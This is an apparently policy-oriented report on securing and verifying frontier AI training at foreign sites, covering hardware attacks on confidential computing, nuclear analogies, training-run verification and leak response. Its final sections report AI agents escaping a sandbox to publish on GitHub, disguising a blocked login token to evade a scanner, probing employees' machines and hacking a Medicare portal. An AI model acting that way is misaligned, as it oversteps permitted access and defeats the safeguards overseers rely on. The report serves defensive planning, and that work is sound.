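A host's promise not to enter protects a tenant from open demands, such as a police officer at the door, but does little to prevent secret entry. In 1985 the United States stopped work on a new embassy building in Moscow after finding that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in its structure, even though the Soviet Union had accepted the Vienna Convention two decades earlier. The people who build a data centre, or later service its cooling and network cables, have similar opportunities. A host can also set off a fire alarm and enter under the emergency exception.

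A thief who gains access to readable weights can quickly copy them elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under three minutes.

To guard against compelled disclosure, a developer can keep its decryption keys, and everyone who can use them, outside the host country. Local staff then have nothing to reveal, even under a court order. The Estonian agreement gives individuals no immunity, so this precaution matters even where the building is inviolable.

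Law doesn't protect a site from a third country either. In September, six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon's cloud business announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). A developer should therefore send encrypted saved copies of the model abroad throughout the run. If it sends one every six hours, it loses at most six hours of training to a strike or seizure, plus the time it needs to find other chips.

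### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is a set of chip features that keep a machine's administrator from copying the weights while the processor works on them. Its three parts are encrypted memory, attestation and key release.

The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts whatever it writes to memory outside the chip. The administrator can start or stop the program but sees only scrambled data. AI chips do this somewhat differently. Nvidia's H100, for instance, does not encrypt its memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the processor, because Nvidia considers it too hard to tap. The H100 encrypts only the data that travels between the chip and the rest of the server.

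Encrypted memory doesn't tell a tenant thousands of kilometres away whether the host has switched the protection on, or which software is running. The chip answers both questions by attestation, a signed statement about its identity and its software. The tenant then releases the key only to a machine that has passed the check:

1. The developer encrypts its weights and data at home and sends them to the host. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it wants to run.
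2. As the machine starts, the chip calculates fingerprints of the software that actually loads.
3. The developer's key server, in its home country, sends the chip a random number, so that the host can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints. If one character of the software has changed, they don't match and the server refuses.
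6. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
7. The chip decrypts the weights and trains. It encrypts each saved copy before the copy leaves the protected area.

The server can require a new attestation every day and refuse further keys if one fails. In a joint project, it could wait for key shares from several governments before step 6. Attestation can also give other governments evidence of what a run did, but a tenant needs it mainly to decide when to release its own key.

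The tenant has to trust the manufacturers, because anyone who can sign as the manufacturer can certify a fake chip. The leading makers of processors and AI chips are American, so a European or Asian developer training in the Gulf would gain some protection from its host by trusting companies under American law.

### What an owner with tools can do

Confidential computing is good at stopping a dishonest administrator or a hacker who gets in over the network, but the host of a training run can also open the machines. Academic teams tested physical attacks of this kind in late 2025 and presented their work at a leading security conference in 2026. One team, led from KU Leuven in Belgium, built a device for about $50 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. With it, they defeated the protection in Intel and AMD processors that used an older type of memory. In a project called TEE.fail,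 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue did much the same with the newer type, using equipment costing under $1,000.

TEE.fail also extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign their attestations. A host with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, so the developer's server will send it the decryption key. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, although the attack was on the server's main processor and not the AI chip. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist attackers with physical access.

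Neither team stole a model from a working cluster, and a large site with guards and cameras would be harder to attack than a laboratory bench, but those guards may work for the host. The equipment is also cheap enough that its price will not deter any government. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around chip-based checks until engineers make substantial progress, and warn that some insecure chips may need to be replaced.

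A thief may need to open only a few servers to steal a model. Seven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, the amount in Nvidia's GB300 systems, can hold a trillion weights. At four chips per server, that is two of the 8,750 servers in a 35,000-chip cluster, although a developer can spread the model across more. Random inspections work well for finding missing chips but would probably miss tampering with so few servers. A tenant that examined 5% of the servers would have only a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two, and it would have to examine 78% to have a 95% chance.

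The tenant therefore needs a seal and a camera on every server, and its own staff to monitor them. The staff should also escort repair crews and destroy failed parts on site. Baker and colleagues count tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

In black-box hosting, the host state provides a site and services but is not allowed to see how the technology works. The uranium-enrichment company Urenco has operated this way in the United States since 2010. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it in 1971 to develop gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the useful part of uranium from the rest. The same machines can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so leaking the design would be dangerous as well as commercially damaging.

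Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, is the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, according to Power Magazine. The company invested about $5 billion in it, according to Urenco USA's *Our history*. The plant operates under a 1992 agreement between the three European governments and the United States. Germany published the agreement in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994).

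In *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain how the secrecy works. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owns the designs and develops and makes the centrifuges. Even in Europe, Urenco runs its plants without access to the technology inside the machines. Urenco and the French company Areva each own half of ETC, but the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff (reproduced in the NRC's *Cardiff Agreement*, 2007) requires governments to ensure that owning shares doesn't give shareholders access to classified information.

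Some classified information does reach the host country. American regulators had to decide whether the plant was safe, and in 1990 the European governments agreed to pass on the classified information needed for the licences, according to the treaty text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1990). Hibbs and Rengifo report that a small number of people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and at Urenco's American subsidiary received some design information. The arrangement still needs attention, and the NRC (2026) scheduled a closed meeting with Urenco USA for 12 May to discuss information security in a planned upgrade of its classified facilities.

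The later *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America and the Four Governments* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2012) gives more detail on how a host can handle such secrets. It covers any further plants that Urenco or Areva might build in the United States, but not Eunice. Classified information normally goes first to the NRC, which must protect it at least as well as the Europeans do. People may see it only if both their own government and one of the agencies have approved them. The American government may use it only for the purposes of the agreement, and these duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the technology stays in the country.

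An AI host could have a few named officials check fire safety and electrical loads in the same way, without seeing any software.

For outgoing data, a developer should copy the Estonian right to send encrypted traffic without restriction rather than the agreement's rules. American law treats much of the data that an enrichment plant produces as secret, even when the technology came from Europe. Under those rules, an American citizen has to compare such data with a list of what the owners already know from their other plants before it goes to European staff. Anything that looks new is held back while the governments consult. A host that reviewed a developer's outgoing files this way would see the weights.

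In the 1992 agreement, the European governments also limited their host to using the enriched uranium for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, asked whether fuel from Eunice could run American power reactors that also make tritium, a gas used in nuclear warheads. He found that the text supported either answer, and the agreement offers only consultation to settle the matter. The US Energy Department has taken the cautious view that tritium production requires uranium enriched with American technology. A developer that forbids military use by its host should say whether the ban covers things the model helps to design.

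Urenco's experience is encouraging, but its host was unusually safe. The United States already had nuclear weapons and had agreed with the Europeans on centrifuge secrecy since 1960. A host without its own frontier model has far more to gain from looking inside the training run. Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen centrifuge design, because they run on any suitable chips, whereas copying a centrifuge takes years of precision engineering.

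### How Khan got the designs

The worst known theft of Urenco's technology came through a subcontractor and did not involve a host. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He copied designs and collected the names of companies that supplied the parts. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned his superiors. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December.

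Pakistan used the designs in its weapons programme, and Hibbs and Rengifo trace the same technology to secret programmes in Libya and Iran. The 1960 secrecy understanding was in force throughout, but Burr notes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that it could not stop him.

The later treaties deal with part of this by keeping the designs in one specialised company and requiring governments to report and investigate any loss, or even a reasonable suspicion of one. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, the Dutch authorities would have to alert their partners promptly if they received a warning like Veerman's.

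But a black box doesn't hide the design of a centrifuge from the people who design, build and repair it. Khan had a legitimate reason to be near the documents, and his employer asked him to translate them. In a data centre, the people in his position would be the chip maker's engineers, repair contractors and anyone who writes the training software. Sealing the host out doesn't protect against them, and it may make the tenant less watchful if managers come to see the host as the only threat.

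### Choosing a combination

The measures differ most in how a tenant would find out that one of them had failed:

| Measure | Main cost | What the tenant has to trust | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity agreement | Long negotiations; concessions to the host | The host's word | At once for a raid or seizure; perhaps never for covert entry |
| Confidential computing | Some lost speed; chips that support it | Chip makers; untouched hardware | A refused attestation if the software changes; no sign if the host has stolen a signing key |
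| Tenant's own guards and seals | Staff and equipment for the life of the site | Those guards, and whoever built the site | A broken seal or a gap in the video |
| Black-box hosting | A separate organisation for design and repairs | Its engineers and subcontractors | Often only when a copy turns up elsewhere |
| Encrypted copies abroad | Storage, network lines, a second site | Whoever holds the keys | A failed test restoration |

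Encrypted copies and home-held keys are cheap, and every tenant should have them. Confidential computing is also worth its price. A host can defeat it, but only by tampering with hardware, which guards and seals might detect. If a run costs $1 billion and confidential computing slows it by 5%, the protection adds about $50 million to the cost. An immunity agreement takes longest to obtain, so a developer should ask for one before it commits money to the site, while it can still go elsewhere.

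Even together, these measures may not stop a host whose intelligence service is willing to work patiently to steal the weights. A developer can then compare the added risk of theft with the savings from training abroad. If training abroad saves $1 billion and a theft would cost $20 billion, the move makes sense only if it raises the chance of theft by less than five percentage points. If that looks doubtful, the developer can train its newest model at home and use the foreign site to run older models, which would be much less valuable to a thief.

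## Verifying a training run without revealing the model

If a site prevents its host from inspecting a training run, other parties with an interest in the run cannot inspect it either. A supplier state may want proof that the run stayed below an agreed size, and a government that contributed files may want proof of how the developer used them. The developer could most simply provide this proof by sharing a copy of the code, data and weights, but that would reveal everything it is trying to protect.

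### What a partner may want proved

The size of a training run is the easiest claim to define. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes limits on the total number of arithmetic operations. Training a model of the usual design takes about six operations per weight for each token (fragment of text) it is trained on. Training a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

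Partners may also want to know which code and data the developer used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives examples of rules they might check. One concerns training data that contains code for cyberattacks. Another limits the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

After training, the claim may be that a data centre only answers users' requests with an approved model and trains nothing. A partner may also want to know that the developer has no undeclared training runs. This is the hardest claim to prove, because even a perfect record of one run doesn't show what chips in another building are doing.

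Baker and colleagues point out that a party that wants to cheat will look for the claim with the weakest check. So a partner gains little by verifying a declared run beyond doubt if it can't account for the developer's other chips.

### Committing to a record and recomputing parts of it

In Shavit's design, the developer keeps a detailed record of the run and proves that parts of it are genuine. He adapted it from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. With some details from Baker and colleagues, the procedure works like this:

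1. Before training, the developer sends the verifier hashes (digital fingerprints) of its code, its settings and its data in the planned order. It adds a long random number to each item first, because the verifier could otherwise hash likely settings until one matched.
2. A public program generates the random starting weights from a short number. This stops the developer from passing off one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights of the last.
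3. During training, the developer regularly saves a full copy of the model's state and sends the verifier its hash. The training between two saved copies is a segment.
4. Once the verifier has all the hashes, it picks segments at random.
5. The developer brings the files for those segments to a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside and keeps nothing afterwards.
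6. The cluster hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes from steps 1 and 3, which exposes any substitution.
7. It repeats the training in each segment and compares the outcome with the next saved copy.
8. It runs any other agreed tests, such as a search of the data for forbidden material. Only "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, and a fail starts an investigation.

Step 3 must come before step 4, because a developer that knew the verifier's choice in advance could run those segments honestly and invent the rest. The developer may also worry that the verifier will pick the segments it is most curious about. To prevent this, each side can choose a random number, send the other its hash, and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers determines which segments are checked, so neither side can steer the choice.

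Step 7 can't require an exact match, because two honest repetitions of the same training drift apart slightly due to small random differences in how the chips calculate. The verifier has to allow enough deviation for honest developers to pass, but not so much that a dishonest one could hide changes. Short segments help because they leave less time for drift.

Baker and colleagues split control of the cluster between the verifier and the developer. The verifier supplies and guards the machines so that the developer can't rig the result. To prevent the verifier from stealing the weights, the developer controls the room around the machines, blocks radio signals and checks people as they leave.

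The procedure has a serious gap in some forms of reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to the data beforehand. Shavit had no clear solution, and Baker and colleagues offer only partial checks on how the developer generated the data. The gap matters more now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a large part of frontier training.

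### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the formula for the chance of at least one leak also gives the chance of finding at least one false segment:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False segments | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
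| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

If a fraction f of a training run would fail a check, a verifier needs roughly 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This number hardly depends on the length of the run, provided that the sample is a small part of it.

The cost depends on how many segments the developer divides the run into. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and each saved copy takes 14 terabytes, which is realistic for a trillion weights plus the running averages used in training. With 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the run and cost $30 million. With 100,000 segments, the same 300 checks cost only $3 million, but the developer has to store ten times as many copies. At $20 per terabyte, storage rises from $2.8 million to $28 million.

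The total cost is lowest, at $18 million, when the run is divided into about 33,000 segments. For 3,000 checks, the cheapest division is about 100,000 segments, with a total cost of $58 million. Catching a cheat a tenth as large therefore costs about three times as much, but still less than 6% of the price of the run. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

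Even a small amount of undeclared data can do damage, however. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025), found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger, whatever the model's size. If a developer scattered them over 250 of 100,000 segments, 300 checks would have a 53% chance of finding at least one. If the developer could fit them all into one segment, the chance would be 0.3%. Detection is harder for a larger model, because the same 250 documents are a smaller share of its training data.

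### False records that recomputation misses

A developer can also join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join, and a verifier would have to recompute 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, as well as fully recomputing a few. The simplest test measures how far the weights moved between saved copies, since a join between unrelated runs produces a jump.

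Another test that takes little compute relies on memorization. A model briefly retains text it has just trained on better than older text, so each saved copy should show traces of the data that the record lists for that point in training. Baker and colleagues count this test among the promising defences, citing experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2023. However, in *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that such a test can't reliably detect data that the developer secretly added, because the declared data leaves its traces whether or not the model also trained on other data. The test is still useful for detecting invented or reordered data.

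Dishonest code is harder to catch. A developer could hide finished weights in its "training data" and write a program that copies them into the model instead of training it. Recomputing the segment would then reproduce the false result exactly. The verifier can guard against this by requiring the developer to divide its program into standard parts, and then substituting the verifier's own code for the part that calculates weight updates.

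Shavit admits that nobody has proved methods of this kind secure, and other researchers have fooled the original proof-of-learning check. But the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the verifier will run. If it must also keep the files, a developer that cheats risks being caught later by tests that don't exist yet.

### Approved models and undeclared runs

To check that a data centre serves only an approved model, the verifier can recompute a random sample of answers to real users and compare the results with the originals. Baker and colleagues think that developers can remove most of the chips' randomness with little overhead when a model is answering questions, so the comparison can be much stricter than for training. The sample should come from past requests, because a cheat could otherwise switch to the approved model whenever it recognised a test.

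A site's network capacity and patterns in its power use can help show that its chips aren't being used for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* (2026), an informal digest of its 2024 report on verification, notes that chips exchange far more data during large-scale training than when they answer requests. A site with limited network capacity can therefore serve a model but would struggle to train one. MIRI warns that these indirect methods are hard to secure against deliberate cheating, particularly as developers get better at spreading training over many sites.

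To detect undeclared runs, the verifier has to account for all the chips' work. Adding up the hours in a host's job log wouldn't reveal that a developer had recorded a job as slower than it was. Suppose 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, work for 90 days. At 40% of their top speed they perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% they perform 7.8 × 10²⁵. A verifier that can't tell the two speeds apart could miss a secret run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Baker and colleagues, actual use ranges from below 1% to around 90% of top speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. They suggest assuming that the developer works efficiently, which leaves less room for secret work but may raise false alarms about honest developers that work inefficiently.

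Shavit proposes that software built into each chip record a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would read these hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each hash to a declared training run.

| Size of the undeclared run | Chips to inspect each year if the owner has 100,000 | If the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
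| About 10²⁵ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| About 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 | 6,020 |

With these numbers, the verifier would have a 90% chance of detecting the run within a month of its end. Larger runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. But he assumed that the verifier knows where all the chips are and that they all carry the recording software. Hundreds of thousands of chips without suitable security features were already in use when he wrote.

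### Information barriers in nuclear inspection

Weapons inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. To confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the design. An information barrier keeps the measurement inside a closed device, which compares it with agreed limits and shows a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such a system. It checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Britain and Norway later built a prototype information barrier together.

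Both sides have to trust the device. The country that owns the warhead fears that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors fear that a hidden switch can turn the lamp green. Whoever has the device alone just before the measurement could tamper with it. One solution is to build several identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. They can't take the one they used, because it may still contain secrets. If the owner has rigged every device, the inspectors will find out. If the owner has rigged only one, the inspectors probably won't have chosen it for the measurement.

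A trusted cluster needs similar treatment. Both sides should also test it with records they know to be false, because a cluster that has never rejected a record may be unable to detect false ones.

Verification is harder for AI training than for warheads because the hardware is harder to inspect. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a radiation detector around a processor from the 1970s, which has only a few thousand transistors and is simple enough to examine thoroughly. An AI chip has tens or hundreds of billions of them. Baker and colleagues suggest taking random chips apart layer by layer under an electron microscope, but that would be slow and expensive, and the verifier would need the manufacturer's designs for comparison.

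A device that never held the secret would be safer still. In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this for warheads. The owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the expected image. If the object is genuine, its radiation fills in exactly what is missing, and the inspector sees a uniform image. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, in which one party proves a statement and reveals nothing else. A proof of this kind for training would make the trusted cluster unnecessary.

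Information barrier designs have been tested, but no arms treaty is known to have used one to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. There is therefore no record of how well the designs work when a government has a strong reason to cheat.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues don't expect any single method to be reliable enough. They propose six layers, each of which could in principle check every claim:

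| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign statements about the code and data they processed | The most direct view of the work | Current chips are hard to secure against states |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
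| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total work; a trusted cluster recomputes samples | They fit existing chips | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | Quick and fairly simple to set up | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff about agreed subjects | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well |
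| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Needs no cooperation | Other members can't easily check the findings |

The first layer would be the most precise, but parts of it rely on confidential computing, which is vulnerable to an owner with physical access. If the chips turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100s would cost about $120 billion at the prices Baker and colleagues use. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can design them for security alone. However, precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions of devices.

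The three layers that rely on people get stronger as more people know about a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18%. AI agents that take over research work shrink the necessary team further, although people still have to build and maintain the data centres.

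Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can more easily recognise and report a false one. Staff would also meet the verifier in person at regular intervals, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Better lie detectors would improve the interviews, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend them because governments could abuse the technology.

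Several layers of verification can be much stronger than one. If three independent layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, only 2.7% of violations would escape all three. Real layers are only partly independent. Recomputation, for example, relies on the same engineers and chips as the sensors used to determine how much work the verifier should look for. But a state that tampers with chips or meters needs people to do it, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

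### How close the methods are to use

Baker and colleagues give no dates, but their 2025 working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, concludes that states could begin with the three layers based on people, while the technical layers need much more research. Harack and colleagues assess types of agreement rather than devices. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their plan combines purpose-built hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can run private computations. MIRI thinks inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, but that existing AI chips may be too weak to protect model tests from a well-equipped state.

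The three agree about what works today but differ mainly over how much future technology will weaken the checks. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will get far more out of the same chips, but they still expect verification to succeed. MIRI treats both developments as core unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues expect sensors to become less useful as dangerous models need less computing, because a harmful run could then fit inside the margin of error.

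The five-year estimate is plausible only if the serious effort has begun, and until recently it had not. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for hardware-based mechanisms in general. Even the higher total is less than the cost of verifying one large run in the example above.

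Research in 2026 has made progress, mostly at small scale. Liu and Sharma's system checks a run while it is in progress, which avoids storing thousands of copies of the model. After each update, it records a compressed summary of the weights. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and compares the results. Altering even a few weights changes the summary, and altering many makes a mismatch in the repeated updates more likely. The system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to affect the model. It also detected attacks on a small model by an opponent who knew how the summary worked.

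Training a model with 2 billion weights took up to 19% longer with this system. Liu and Sharma describe it as the first practical system of its kind for models with more than a billion weights, but a frontier model may have 500 times as many. They designed it to make scientific papers more trustworthy. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine. They assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which may be reasonable for a university laboratory but not for a government with an intelligence service.

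Other work addresses parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. It does not address whether the declared work obeys the rules. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that signs records of data, settings and results, but only for fairly simple models that analyse tables and images.

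Researchers disagree about zero-knowledge proofs. Liu and Sharma consider them too slow, citing a system that needs just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model, each update of a model with a trillion weights would take about a day. But Liu and Sharma also cite a June 2026 preprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. An official can reasonably fund this research but shouldn't sign an agreement that depends on it.

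The known pilot involving OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested private evaluation of a model, which is easier than verifying how a developer trained it. A useful next pilot would recompute random segments of a real commercial training run while a separate, funded team tries to pass off falsified segments as real.

### When the partners share a project

Allies that build a model together can use simpler verification methods than rivals can. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the money or equipment. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, whose members pooled industries central to their security. In an AI project, members can send their own staff to the control room, check invoices against the chips, and question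 the engineers when a figure looks wrong. They may also accept a cluster that the project itself runs, provided several members oversee it.

Members will still hide training methods from one another, since some have AI companies that would profit from knowing them. Yes-or-no answers protect methods less well than they protect weights. A trillion weights contain about 16 trillion bits, and a pass or fail reveals at most one, so 300 results would reveal almost nothing about the weights. But a single bit can reveal whether the run uses a particular technique, and a rival company might pay a great deal to know that. Members should therefore agree on the tests before the run and let the developer object to any that would expose a method. They should also receive one result for the whole set of checks rather than one for each segment.

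All members can take part in choosing the segments. If nine governments each contribute a random number, the choice is random as long as at least one of them is honest and none sees the others' numbers before choosing its own. A small member then gets the same protection as a large one without paying for its own cluster.

A project that buys training from a commercial operator can tie payment to the checks. In *OVIG* (2026), the operator commits to its record, a committee recomputes random segments of it, and the operator gets paid only if every recomputed segment passes. This gives the operator a strong reason to do the work properly, but an honest operator can lose its payment to a false alarm. If a correctly computed segment fails by accident one time in 10,000, this would happen 3% of the time with 300 checks and 26% of the time with 3,000. The contract should therefore require a second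 recomputation before the project withholds any money.

Undeclared runs on the project's own chips are easier to prevent than to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals in which a large run can't start until every party has signed it cryptographically. In a project with nine members, this rule would give each member a veto, so the project might prefer to require six or seven signatures, as with the key to the weights.

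Verifying the joint training run does not cover a member's other chips. The lead country could follow every rule of the joint project and still train a better model in a national laboratory, using what it learned from its partners. Few governments would open such a laboratory even to close allies. If the other members want assurance about what happens there, they need a separate agreement with the kind of checks that rivals would use.

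## Detecting a leak and responding to it

A lead country that uses its partners' methods in a national laboratory takes nothing away from them, so they may not notice for years. British and American officials took about eight years to find out what Klaus Fuchs had given away. Partners can't count on noticing quickly, but they can agree in advance on what to do once they notice:

1. Whoever sees a sign of a leak, such as an odd entry in an access log, records it and the time.
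2. Security staff contain the leak. They copy the logs first, because shutting down a machine can erase evidence, and then cut connections, cancel passwords and replace key shares.
3. The party that held the information tells its owner and the other partners by a fixed deadline, even if it knows very little.
4. Investigators who don't answer to any suspect trace the source.
5. The owner assesses the damage. Until the logs show otherwise, it assumes that the recipient has everything the source could reach.
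6. The members decide whether to keep sharing with the party that leaked, and on what terms.

The third step may alert the culprit, so the first notice should cover what leaked and what the partners need to change, but not how the investigators hope to find the source.

### Why copied weights leave no gap

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency aims to detect within a month if a state diverts one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb. Counting files would not reveal that a thief has copied model weights, because the originals stay in place.

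The main evidence is the access log, which records who opened a file, when, from which machine and where the data went. It works well for documents, because a specialist who usually opens ten reports a week stands out after opening 400 in one night. It is much less useful for weights, because every machine that runs the model reads all of them in normal operation.

Security staff therefore have to concentrate on what leaves the site. Suppose a developer sends a 14-terabyte saved copy of its model abroad every six hours, or 56 terabytes a day. A thief who hides 2 terabytes of weights in one day's traffic increases it by less than 4%. Spread over 100 days, the theft adds less than 0.04% a day, and no one watching a traffic graph would see it. A better check is a separate device, outside the administrators' control, that compares every outgoing byte with a list of files that two people have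 approved. The device still can't detect weights that someone carries out on a disk.

The last chance to detect a leak comes when the model appears elsewhere. A developer can train its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, then ask that question of any service it suspects of running the model. This may catch a thief who sells access to the model, but not an intelligence service that uses it in private.

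### An AI agent that published a training method

Containment often fails because people read leaked material before security staff can respond. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a leak by one of the company's models. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better way to shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of training. It had instructions to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But contest entrants are supposed to post on the public code site GitHub, and the model followed that rule instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub.

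OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest, so a method leaked by one developer's AI agent reached another developer's agent. The method probably had little commercial value, but OpenAI could not have taken back a valuable one either.

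In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token in its code and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It replayed a small set of earlier failures and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, though no outsider has confirmed this. OpenAI judged the failures they missed to be minor, including one in which the model had tried to log in to other employees' machines without good reason.

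Given these incidents, an access list should allow no internet connection for any agent that can read protected files, because even a clear instruction not to publish them is not enough. The list should also name whose instructions the agent follows, since the agent may find conflicting ones in the material it reads, as the OpenAI model did.

Each agent needs its own entry and its own login, both of which expire when the task ends. If an agent uses an employee's password, the log records only the employee's name, and investigators can't tell which of the two opened a file.

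The risk of a breakout depends more on the number of sessions than on the number of agents. If an agent breaks out in one session in 10,000, a project that runs 1,000 sessions a day should expect a breakout about every ten days. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so when one member's agent leaks, all the members should suspend that model until its developer has found the cause.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

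In June 2026 another OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The company had asked it to research medical spending. When the Medicare statistics portal refused it some information, it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

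| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
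| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | 92 |

If OpenAI had been required to report a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, its email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner, and the total delay would have fallen from 83 days to 57. A 24-hour deadline would have saved only two more days. Almost two thirds of the delay came before OpenAI's security team had documented anything, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that part.

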